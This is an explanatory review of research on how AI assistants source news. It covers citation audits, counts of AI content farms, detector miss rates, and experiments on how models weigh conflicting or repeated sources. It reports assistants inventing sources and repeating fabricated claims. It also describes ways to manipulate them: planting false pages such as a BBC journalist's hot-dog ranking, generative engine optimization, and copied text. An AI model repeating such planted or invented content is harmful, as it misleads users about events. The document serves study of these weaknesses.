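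Assistants did badly on fast-moving stories. When asked about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47% of their answers had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had happened two months earlier, so coverage was no longer scarce, but reports had given a succession of different tolls and an assistant had to work out which was current.

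The study provides little evidence about content farms because its prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which steered them away from unreliable sites. A list of trusted sites would not have caught every error. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical segment from Radio France, a reputable broadcaster, as though it were reporting.

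In J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*, Montreal journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy describes asking seven chatbots each morning in September 2025 for the five most important news events in Quebec, with a link to an article for each. He let the chatbots choose their sources. Of 839 responses, 37% included a complete, working link to an article. Another 18% cited government pages, lobby groups or nonexistent sources instead of news outlets. Gemini reported a school bus drivers' strike and cited "fake-example.ca", an outlet it had made up. A technical problem with the buses had actually caused the disruption.

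Roy judged 47% of the summaries accurate, a figure that includes four cases of plagiarism. The share seems to apply only to responses with working links, since Wilkins (2026), in *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, reports 142 accurate summaries among 311 such links. One person rated everything, in one province and mostly on local news, so the results are hard to generalize to other places. A study that counts citations to content farms from the addresses alone could be wrong, because some cited addresses never existed and look much like obscure news sites until someone tries to open them.

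In the oldest of these tests, in February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and signalled doubt only fifteen times. The test is now mainly of historical interest. Most of these products have changed a great deal since, and identifying an excerpt is a different task from answering a question about the day's events.

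Its finding about copies is probably less dated. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, so ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's republished copy of a USA Today article. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune but cited an unofficial copy of one of its stories. In both cases the tool found the right text on another site, and a content farm that rewrites other people's reporting can supply nearly the same text.

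## Counting AI content farms and finding them in citations

How often assistants cite copied or invented articles depends on how many such articles are online and how readily assistants link to them. NewsGuard has been counting the sites that publish them since 2023. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), a Northwestern University paper, checked for signs of AI writing in the pages that four assistants cited. Both figures depend on software that detects AI text, so its mistakes affect both.

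### NewsGuard's criteria

Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's running tally, list a site as an AI content farm if it meets four criteria:

- There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content.
- There is strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight, for instance because chatbot error messages appear in its articles.
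- An average reader could assume that human journalists write it, given its layout or its bland name.
- The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

Typical names are Times Business News and Business Post, and a typical site publishes dozens of articles a day.

NewsGuard first found the sites through leftover error messages. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, NewsGuard's analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, using several search engines and a media monitoring platform, then used text classification to confirm that AI had written most or all of each site. They had found 49 sites in seven languages by April 2023. All 49 had published at least one article containing a message such as "as an AI language model", Rappler reported. The method could therefore find only sites whose operators had failed to remove these messages.

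By March 2026 NewsGuard had a much better tool, a data feed built with Pangram Labs, whose software estimates whether AI wrote a text (NewsGuard, 2026). The software flags news and information sites where a substantial portion of the content appears to be AI-written, and NewsGuard's analysts review the flagged sites to remove false positives.

The announcement lists only three criteria, leaving out the one about human oversight, although the tracker still listed all four when NewsGuard updated it five days later. A local paper that has AI draft its stories and an editor check them, but doesn't tell its readers, would count as a content farm under the three criteria but not under the four. A detector can estimate whether AI wrote an article but can't tell whether anyone checked it, so that judgement is now left to the reviewers, who may not make it.

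### From 49 sites to 3,749

| Date | Sites on NewsGuard's list |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 49 |
| November 2024 | 1,121 |
| May 2025 | nearly 1,300 |
| January 2026 | 2,089 |
| March 2026 | 3,006 |
| August 2026 or later | 3,749 |

The November 2024 figure comes from O'Connor's *Watch Out* (2024), and the May 2025 figure from a Nieman Lab article quoted in beSpacific's *AI-generated news sites spout viral slop from forgotten URLs*. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite the tracker's count of 2,089 sites as of 13 January 2026, though that number may already have been some months old. The latest figure is in an undated heading on a NewsGuard page that also lists its reports up to August 2026.

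Between November 2024 and May 2025 the list grew by about 30 sites a month. In March 2026 NewsGuard put the growth at 300 to 500 a month. Some of that acceleration is surely real, but a better detector also finds farms that had been online for years without leaving an error message in an article. The first sweep with a new tool adds these older farms along with the new ones, and the totals don't separate the two.

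The later figure fits that explanation. At 300 to 500 new sites a month, the list would have reached between 4,500 and 5,500 by mid-August, but it stood at 3,749. The heading may have been out of date, or NewsGuard may have removed sites that closed. Otherwise, growth slowed considerably once the backlog was on the list.

NewsGuard's list is also far from complete. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, four times NewsGuard's total for all 16 languages it covers. Manach's criteria may be looser, but a gap that large is hard to explain by definitions alone. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites Manach found, so a single operator can add dozens to the total.

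DoubleVerify, a firm that measures online advertising, found more than five times as many AI "slop" sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, with four times the traffic, according to *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). Monthly requests for ads on such pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. DoubleVerify includes low-quality AI sites of any kind, not only news, and like NewsGuard it sells tools for avoiding them. Its figures still show the same upward trend as NewsGuard's, and ad requests measure activity more directly than a list of sites does.

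### How a content farm makes money

Most farms make their money from programmatic advertising, in which software sells the ad space on a page while the page loads. An advertiser sets a budget and an audience, and the system places the ads on whatever sites reach that audience, often without the advertiser knowing which ones. The site's owner earns money from each visit, whether or not the article is true.

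Readers often reach these sites through Google. Press Gazette reports that site owners in France earn money from Google's AdSense ads and get visitors from Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles on Android phones and in Google's apps. Manach found that Discover had recommended entirely false AI-written stories, including one claiming that banknotes would cease to exist in France from October 2025.

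Content farms cost very little to build and run. A NewsGuard analyst built one for $100, according to O'Connor. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), DoubleVerify found a single group running more than 200 sites at less than $2.25 per article page. If a page earned one cent per visit, it would cover that cost within 225 visits. In prompts left exposed in the sites' code, the group told the model to open with "the most sensational or shocking points" and to put fear, anger, shock or relief into every paragraph.

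Large companies unintentionally pay for much of this. In 2023 NewsGuard found 393 ads from 141 major brands on 55 AI-generated sites, according to MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers*. In October 2025 a farm called "News 24" falsely reported that Coca-Cola, which doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to cancel its sponsorship over the rapper Bad Bunny's halftime show. The story carried ads from Expedia, AT&T and others.

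The same incentive applies to breaking news, when many people search for the same thing at once. An operator who waits for the facts misses the surge in searches and gains nothing by waiting. NewsGuard's *June Brand Risk Briefing* found ads from 21 major brands on content farms that had published fabricated stories about the disappearance of a woman named Nancy Guthrie.

NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 listed sites, about 12%, to Storm-1516, the Russian operation whose claims NewsGuard used in a 2024 chatbot audit. These sites serve more to spread the operation's stories than to earn ad revenue.

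### Old domains with new owners

A new site has no readers and no links from other sites, which is a problem for operators who depend on search traffic. They can avoid it by taking over an old domain. Many of the 200 sites DoubleVerify found were on domains whose previous owners had let the registration lapse, and one had belonged to a financial blogger who died. The new operators inherited the domains' history and some of their visitors.

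Some operators buy publications that are still running. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought outlets covering subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, then filled them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month across its network, which outsiders can't easily check. The company began deleting large amounts of content when the reporters asked questions. Thirteen days after the investigation appeared, they reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that it had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

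Spammers can also take over part of a respectable site. 404 Media's *Why Was Nvidia Hosting Blogs About 'Brazilian Facesitting Fart Games'?* describes an events site that the chipmaker Nvidia seemed to have abandoned. A spam marketing operation had posted more than 62,000 AI-generated articles there. The reporters found similar pages on domains belonging to Stanford, NPR and the US government.

A filter that flags domains registered the same day would have caught the fake Bondi site, but it would miss a content farm on a domain registered in 2009 and sold last spring. If a human reviewer rated the site before the sale, that rating will also be wrong until someone revises it.

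An ad-funded farm earns nothing from an assistant's citation unless the user clicks through. Even so, Jordaan reports that operators now rewrite real journalism to rank in AI search as well as in Discover. Marketers call this generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing pages to make AI assistants more likely to cite them.

### Winners and losers of an unfinished update

In *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray, writing as lilyraynyc, gives an example of such articles filling a gap in the news. Google occasionally makes a broad change to its ranking system, called a core update, which takes a while to roll out. Site owners immediately want to know which sites gained or lost visitors.

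While the March 2026 update was still rolling out, Ray found multiple AI-generated articles that claimed to list its "winners and losers." Their headlines matched what people were searching for, but the articles opened with generic remarks about core updates and then described the winners and losers without naming a single site.

Ray doesn't report that an assistant cited these articles, but describes an earlier case in which one cited something similar. In 2025 Ray asked Perplexity for the latest news about search, and it described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". There was no such update, and Google stopped naming its core updates years ago. Perplexity had cited two posts on search marketing agencies' blogs, and Ray judged both posts to be AI-generated. Months later, Ray writes, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers would still explain what the update had changed.

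Ray thinks an invented detail appears in one AI-written article, automated sites copy it, and an assistant then finds the same detail on several pages. This is plausible and would explain why the error has lasted so long. But Ray hasn't traced which page copied which, and a consultant who looks for errors in a specialist field will find more than an ordinary user would notice.

### AI-written pages in 2,848 answers

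Allaham and Diakopoulos tried to measure what Ray had noticed in individual cases. They collected 712 questions that people had asked AI search tools, 175 on politics, 257 on health and 280 on the environment. The political and health questions came from Search Arena, a public collection of conversations from spring 2025, and the environmental ones from the 2023 records of a climate chatbot used mostly in France. They kept only questions in English and dropped those about countries other than the United States.

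A script typed each question into the ordinary websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collected the links in each answer. Google and OpenAI had objected to Full Fact's tests on the grounds that a developer interface doesn't show what users see. That objection therefore doesn't apply here.

The 2,848 answers linked to 26,266 different pages. The script could extract text from 19,154, or 73%. Many of the others were PDFs, videos, images or pages that no longer opened. Pangram rated 2,916 of the readable pages as highly likely to be AI-written, 140 as likely, 283 as possibly and 15,815 as unlikely. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out the "possibly" group because they couldn't tell whether the rating meant joint authorship or an uncertain detector. The "highly likely" and "likely" groups together came to 3,056 pages, about 16% of the readable ones.

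The assistants differed widely:

| Assistant | Pages cited | Pages Pangram judged AI-written | Published share | Share calculated from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 1,614 | 27.8% | 26.9% |
| Gemini | 5,168 | 782 | 14.7% | 15.1% |
| Perplexity | 5,636 | 472 | 9.4% | 8.4% |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 765 | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The published shares don't quite match the shares calculated from the published counts, but the order is the same. The calculated shares are too low to compare with the overall 16%, because the number of pages cited includes those the script couldn't read.

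ChatGPT's share of AI-written citations is low partly because it linked to almost 15 pages per answer, about twice as many as Gemini. Across the 712 questions, both cited roughly 1.1 AI-written pages per question, compared with 2.3 for Copilot and 0.7 for Perplexity. A user who opens one link at random is less likely to land on an AI-written page with ChatGPT than with Gemini, but the two models had about the same amount of AI-written text to draw on.

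AI-written pages made up 16.3% of the pages cited on health, the highest share of any topic, followed by 13.3% on the environment and 11.1% on politics.

### Where the pages came from

The assistants relied on a few familiar sites and a very large number of obscure ones. The 25 most-cited domains, dominated by Wikipedia, government agencies and scientific publishers, received 23.8% of the citations. Of all the domains cited, 59.1% appeared only once and another 16.5% twice.

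Nearly all the AI-written pages were on obscure sites, and only 2.9% came from the top 25 domains. Copilot, which had the highest share of AI-written pages, also had the smallest share of citations going to its own top 25 domains, at 15.6% against 28% to 32% for the other three assistants. Allaham and Diakopoulos don't test whether one caused the other, but an assistant that spreads its citations more widely will presumably cite more unvetted sites.

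Blocking these pages one domain at a time would be hard because they were spread over 1,754 domains, two-thirds of which had only one. Some domains had many more, though. Allaham and Diakopoulos list the 35 domains with the most AI-written pages, and Pangram judged every readable page on 22 of them to be AI-written. Those 22 supplied 457 pages, about 15% of the total. Five of them are sections of one site, sustainability-directory.com, which had 99 such pages in all, more than any other site on the list. A developer could remove a fair number of pages by checking the few sites whose cited articles were all judged AI-written.

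Most of the 35 aren't news sites. Many are explainer sites on health and the environment, such as biologyinsights.com. Reddit had 61 AI-written pages out of 520, and the Times of India had 35 out of 78. Another 44 were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers. One domain, factually.co, describes itself on its homepage as an "AI-powered research tool", so it probably wouldn't count as a content farm under NewsGuard's test, which requires that a site hide its use of AI. But when Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the AI-written pages by hand, they found no disclosure of AI use on any of them.

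The 16% therefore refers to AI-written pages, and the share of those that come from content farms is unknown. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not compare their domains with NewsGuard's list, which NewsGuard supplies only on request. That comparison would be the most direct way to find out how often assistants cite known farms.

### How much the detector missed

Before relying on Pangram, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on texts whose origin they knew. They collected 200 texts written by people before 2022 and had recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write another 200. Pangram classified all 400 correctly, as did GPTZero, a rival detector.

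The detectors did much worse on articles from real websites. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested 105 recent articles, 15 from each of seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. Pangram rated 58 as AI-written, 17 as mixed and 30 as human. After weighing the confidence scores, the researchers counted 14 of the mixed articles as AI-written, bringing the total to 72. Pangram missed the other 33, or 31.4%, and GPTZero missed 32. The two detectors disagreed on 19 articles, so they didn't miss all the same ones.

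If Pangram misses 31.4% of AI-written pages and never mistakes human writing for AI, the 16% of readable pages it flagged are 68.6% of the AI-written ones. The true share would then be about 23% (16% divided by 0.686).

There are several reasons to treat the 23% as a rough guide:

- Nobody knows that AI wrote all 105 articles. Content farms also copy human articles word for word, and a detector that calls a stolen article human is right. If most of the 33 were copies, the true share is close to 16%.
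- The test sites covered news, entertainment, lifestyle and technology. Pangram may do better or worse on the health and environmental pages that made up most of the citations.
- The rules differed. Allaham and Diakopoulos counted most of the mixed articles as AI-written in the test, but in the main study they left out the "possibly" group. If none of the 17 mixed articles counted, the miss rate would be 44.8% and the corrected share about 29%.
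- Some human pages may have ended up in the 16%. Finding no false alarms among 200 texts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which would bring the 23% down to between 21% and 22%. The 200 texts also predate ChatGPT, so they include nobody who writes a draft and has a chatbot polish it.

If none of the unreadable pages was AI-written, the AI-written share of all cited pages would be 11.6%. Allaham and Diakopoulos call their 16% a lower bound, which is reasonable for the readable pages if Pangram's false-positive rate is as low as its maker reports, about one in 10,000.

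Misses of this kind should affect NewsGuard's count less, because Pangram will usually flag plenty of articles on a site that has hundreds, even if it misses a third. But if a farm's model or prompts happen to produce text that Pangram can't recognise, it would miss most of the farm's articles, and the site would never reach a reviewer.

### Old questions and accurate pages

None of this measures what happens during a breaking event. Typical questions in the set asked whether two medicines are safe to take together, or how far the sea will rise in ten years. Some political questions were about news, such as Donald Trump's tariffs, but they dated from spring 2025.

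The share could be higher or lower for an event a few hours old. Politics, the topic closest to the news, had the lowest share of AI-written pages, perhaps because government sites and large publishers cover it thoroughly. An assistant asked about a major earthquake may likewise find plenty of professional reporting. The share could be higher when there is a data void, such as the identity of an unnamed suspect, so 16% isn't a reliable estimate for either case.

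Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that AI-generated content isn't necessarily of low quality. They did not check the facts on any of the pages, or whether the answers repeated anything from them. A machine-written summary of sea-level research can draw on decades of published work and may well be accurate, but a model asked to write up a shooting an hour after it happened has only a police alert and some social media posts to go on, and will probably invent the rest.

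## What assistants weigh when choosing among sources

An AI-written page among the search results does little harm if the assistant bases its answer on a better page. That choice depends on how the assistant weighs its sources. Developers don't publish this information, so researchers have to infer it by counting links and running experiments.

An assistant weighs sources when it searches, when it chooses which pages to link to, and when two pages contradict each other and it must follow one or acknowledge the conflict. Audits of commercial products mostly record only the links, so they give indirect evidence about the search. Most of the evidence on conflicts comes from laboratory experiments.

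### What the search system offers

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with the first page of results from Google and Bing. It used 55,936 queries, most of them built from terms trending on Google and X in July and August 2025. The queries are therefore more recent than most query sets, though 44% concerned entertainment or sport.

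The AI engines linked to 4.3 pages per answer on average, compared with 10.3 on an ordinary results page. Of all the domains in the data, 38% appeared in both AI and ordinary search, and 37% appeared only in AI search. Where the two overlapped, the AI engines drew most on the top result.

An assistant does more than condense Google's first page of results, because its rewritten queries can bring in sites that the user's own words wouldn't have found. Zhang and colleagues conclude that every AI engine except ChatGPT cites less popular sites than ordinary search does. Their traffic rankings support this when the comparison is with Google, but not when it is with Bing. The median site ranked 746th in the world for Google, 2,412th for Bing, 713th for ChatGPT, 1,362nd for Perplexity and 3,912th for Copilot.

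All these figures describe links, so they reflect both what the search returned and how the model used it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects by comparing models from the same company. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of expert question-and-answer sites, to ten models from five companies, and could check 761,495 citations against the cited pages. A language model then graded whether each type of source suited the subject, so a health agency scored well on a medical question and a personal blog scored badly.

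By this measure, 27.1% of the citations came from unsuitable sources. The rate was 8.0% for GPT-5 and 30.1% for Claude Haiku. The company that made the model accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability, while model size and reasoning ability had little effect. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented its sources less often than the ordinary version (18.0% of citations against 34.1%), but their rates of citing unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points.

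Seo and colleagues infer that the search system mostly determines which sources appear. The inference is reasonable but uncertain because, with only two models per company, the company effect also includes shared training and instructions. The largest gap within a company, 6.3 points between GPT-5 and its smaller version, suggests that the model has some influence. Still, the findings give developers little reason to hope that a smarter model will compensate for poor search results.

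Assistants can give readers the same answer while relying on very different sources. In one example, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

### What the model links to

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied which news outlets assistants cite in answers to real users' questions. The data came from Search Arena, the public collection that also supplied some of Allaham and Diakopoulos's questions. The study covered about 24,000 conversations with twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, recorded between March and May 2025. The conversations contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news sites.

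Yang matched the news sites with a list of quality ratings compiled from several rating organisations. Among the citations with a rating, 96.2% of OpenAI's went to high-quality outlets, compared with 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's. OpenAI's models also concentrated their news citations on far fewer outlets. Their top twenty outlets received 67.3% of these citations, compared with 31.9% for Google and 28.5% for Perplexity. Reuters alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations.

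In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, covering health, climate, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters. They entered each claim into the assistants' ordinary chat websites in six wordings, three from a user who wanted to check the claim and three from one who believed it. They then sorted the cited sources using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets.

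| Assistant | Credible sources (%) | Non-credible sources (%) | Links per chat | Chats citing a disinformation site (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3 | 0.7 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0 | 1.1 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 2.3 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 71.4 | 2.0 | 20 | 15 |

The last column matters most to a user. Only about one in fifty of GPT-5's rated sources was non-credible, but it gave so many links that one chat in seven included a disinformation site. A longer list of sources looks more thorough but is also more likely to include a bad one.

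An assistant that rarely cites non-credible sources can still rely on them heavily when it does. Vykopal and colleagues split assistants' answers into individual factual statements and checked each one against the cited pages. Qwen Chat rarely cited a non-credible source, but in the answers where it did, such sources supported around 60% of the statements.

The believer's wording raised the share of non-credible sources for GPT-4o from 1.8% to 2.7% and barely changed it for the others. Users had a much larger effect on Grok after the Bondi attack, but the claims tested here had already been corrected. Between 16% and 35% of the links went to fact-checking sites, because the researchers had chosen claims that fact-checkers had covered. Such pages don't yet exist when someone asks about an unnamed gunman two hours after a shooting.

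The two audits rank the companies in opposite orders, with OpenAI best in Yang's data and worst in Vykopal and colleagues' data. Other work doesn't resolve this disagreement. *SourceBench* (2026) grades cited pages on eight qualities, such as relevance and the author's authority, and ranks GPT-5 first and Perplexity's Sonar Pro among the lowest.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Yang looked only at news outlets, while Vykopal and colleagues included every rated source. In their audit, about 27% of GPT-5's sources fell between credible and non-credible, a group that includes all social media. An assistant can cite excellent newspapers and many Reddit posts in the same answer. The products also differed, since Search Arena ran models on a comparison platform and Vykopal and colleagues used the public websites.

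The evidence on reasoning also conflicts. GPT-5 automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 chats, and 85.8% of its sources were credible in those chats, compared with 69.8% in the rest. Seo and colleagues found almost no such benefit when they compared paired models. Their comparison is better evidence, because ChatGPT may have switched modes on questions that had better sources.

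Users do not seem to push developers towards better sources. Yang examined 1,534 cases in which a person chose between two answers that both cited news. The quality of the cited outlets was not significantly associated with the choice. People did prefer longer answers, so a company that tuned its assistant on such choices would teach it to write longer ones.

### Whether AI search draws on worse sources

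Yang found that low-quality outlets were rare but did not compare the results with ordinary search. An earlier audit that Yang reviews, by Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025), made that comparison using more than 80,000 queries across eleven countries. In that audit, an AI search tool that combined GPT-4o with a news feed returned more low-quality content than Google News.

Zhang and colleagues found AI search neither clearly better nor clearly worse than traditional search. On Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility scores, Bing did best, four of the six AI engines fell between Bing and Google, and Gemini came last. This ranking is a poor guide to which engines cite junk, because Gemini's low score came largely from Wikipedia, which received 41% of its rated citations and which the rating site places slightly below the midpoint. Bing scored high largely because 28% of its rated results were pages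 on bing.com.

A bigger problem is that all three audits judged only sites that somebody had already rated. Yang's quality ratings cover 81% of the news citations, and news made up only 9% of all citations. Vykopal and colleagues left unrated sites out of their percentages, and Zhang and colleagues left them out of their credibility comparison. The fake site that named Edward Crabtree was a few hours old when Grok repeated its story, so it would have been missing from all of these scores.

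The audits therefore support only the claim that when assistants cite outlets with a known record, that record is usually good. They can't measure how often assistants cite sites with no record, where Allaham and Diakopoulos found nearly all the AI-written pages. For breaking news, that frequency matters more.

### When two pages disagree

Early research on how models handle conflicting pages had discouraging results. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", then asked it to answer the question. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

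They then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either left the win rate unchanged or lowered it, while making the text more relevant to the question raised it. Putting "The following text is about the question" and the question itself at the top of a page made it win noticeably more often. This preference for relevance favours the fabricated story that names a gunman.

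Wan and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. The researchers also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models were given only the text. The results therefore can't show whether a model would have favoured Reuters over an unknown blog if it had been given both names.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models choose between conflicting accounts. For each of a set of invented people, buildings and companies, they wrote two versions of the facts that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had a model choose between them. Because everything was fictional, the model had no prior knowledge to rely on, much as with a real event an hour old.

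They ran each choice twice, without sources and then with a source attached to each version, and subtracted:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

If a model gives answer A a 50% chance when no sources are named, and 62% when A is attributed to a government office and answer B to a social media user, its preference for the government office is 12 percentage points. The text of the answers stays the same, so only the source names can cause the change.

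All 13 models, from four open-weight families, gave more weight to a fact with a named source than to one without. Eleven of them favoured both governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also leaned towards newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Giving newspapers extra weight is better than ignoring the source, but it would not stop a content farm. Schuster and colleagues invented the newspapers in their experiment by filling templates such as "The [place] Herald" with fictional towns, and the models still favoured them. A bland, newspaper-like name is one of the signs NewsGuard uses to identify content farms, and in this experiment such a name was enough to earn extra weight.

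Repetition was a greater weakness. When two social media accounts gave one version in two identical tables and a government source gave the other, every model switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 34 points. The shift was still 30 points when the same account appeared twice, which adds no evidence. But when a single table credited both accounts, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of accounts. Automated sites that copy one another produce this kind of repetition with little effort.

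Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Retraining one small model worked better, cutting the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping most of its preference for institutions. Nobody knows yet whether that would carry over to real web pages, which rarely repeat each other word for word. The models also had to choose immediately, without reasoning first, and the test included none of the large commercial models.

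### Real outlets and newer models

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models using the names of real outlets. For each of 3,855 events, the models had to pick one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the choices shifted with the names. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would pick a right-leaning article if it carried one of those outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

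A model may also fail to recognize a source from its handle. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given the service's name, but in only 53% when given its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such confusion. A model that can't reliably match a real handle to its owner may trust an impostor as if it were the real outlet.

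In their tests, larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones, which suggests that the source may matter more as models improve. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, ran a more direct check on twelve models, including recent ones. They studied shopping, hotel bookings and academic papers, not news. In one experiment they took two items that met a request equally well, one from a site the model tended to favour and one from a site it tended to avoid, and swapped the site names. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose an item when it carried the favoured name.

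| Model, oldest first in each family | Shopping | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.5 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 41.4 | 6.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |

Every model in the study weighs the source to some degree, and newer models probably weigh it more in some families. Among the three Qwen models, which are similar in size, the source's name matters more in the newer ones. Song and colleagues report the same trend for Llama, but the older Llama models are also much smaller, so age and size are hard to separate. The two GPT models show no clear trend.

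Favouring certain sites isn't always good for the user. In searches with the original names, when an item from a favoured site met one requirement fewer than an item from an avoided site, and the model picked only one of them, it picked the worse item 68% of the time. When the avoided site had the worse item in the same situation, the model picked it 2% of the time. The preference was also stronger when information was missing. If a listing gave no price, models assumed that a favoured shop would be cheap, and adding the price weakened the effect. Early news reports are missing a lot of information. If models treat them the same way, the source's name will matter most when the report has the least information, which would help Reuters and any site that can pass for it.

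A model's account of which sources it trusts is a poor guide to which ones it relies on. Wan and colleagues found little relation between the paragraphs a model called convincing and the ones that swayed its answer. Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated preferences were the reverse of their behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. A stated preference may also have no practical effect. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found that models rated a text about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when its label credited their own source instead of another, but they always used the text to correct their earlier mistakes under either label.

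### Publishers that block crawlers, and publishers with licences

Some of what looks like a model's poor judgement begins with publishers blocking crawlers. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers that may not fetch its pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, but a company that honours it will have nothing from that site to offer its model.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues (2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. About 60% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, against 9% of the misinformation sites. This is probably because newspapers sell their articles and don't want chatbots to give them away, while propagandists want their articles read as widely as possible, including by crawlers.

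The 60% figure overstates how much reliable news the assistants are missing. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and for search, so a newspaper can opt out of training and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. The audits also found many links to good outlets. The effect is more likely to show up in particular stories, like the USA Today article that ChatGPT cited from Yahoo.

An assistant appears to cite a publisher more often when its developer has a licence to use the publisher's articles, usually in return for payment. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, it named Reuters, the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Time, El País, The Atlantic and Le Monde among its partners. In Yang's data from the following spring, those seven received 50.7% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. Of the seven, only the Associated Press made Google's top twenty, with 2.0%, and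 only Reuters and the Associated Press made Perplexity's, with 2.4% between them.

This is suggestive, but Yang didn't test the effect of licences. OpenAI may have signed deals with outlets it would have ranked highly anyway. A deal also doesn't guarantee that the assistant uses the licensed text. Perplexity cited an unofficial copy of a Texas Tribune story even though the two were partners.

If licences do explain much of the pattern, they improve the sources for national and international news, which already has the most coverage. The publishers OpenAI named are large. In a small town, an early correction may come from a local paper, as it did after the Sutherland Springs shooting, and such a paper may block AI crawlers and have no licence.

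## Fifty-six planted pages: an experiment on data voids

Audits that rely on ratings can't measure how often assistants cite sites that nobody has rated. Publishing a false page on purpose avoids this problem, because whoever wrote it knows what it claims and when it went online. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tried this with a page that took 20 minutes to write. That October, Guerra and colleagues reported a controlled experiment with 56 such pages.

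### The hot dog champion

Germain published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with little traffic. The page claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked Germain first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to appear.

Less than 24 hours later, the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to the BBC article, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Some answers included a note that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. The title of Schneier's post is misleading, because training a new model takes far longer than a day.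 The assistants must have found the page when they searched.

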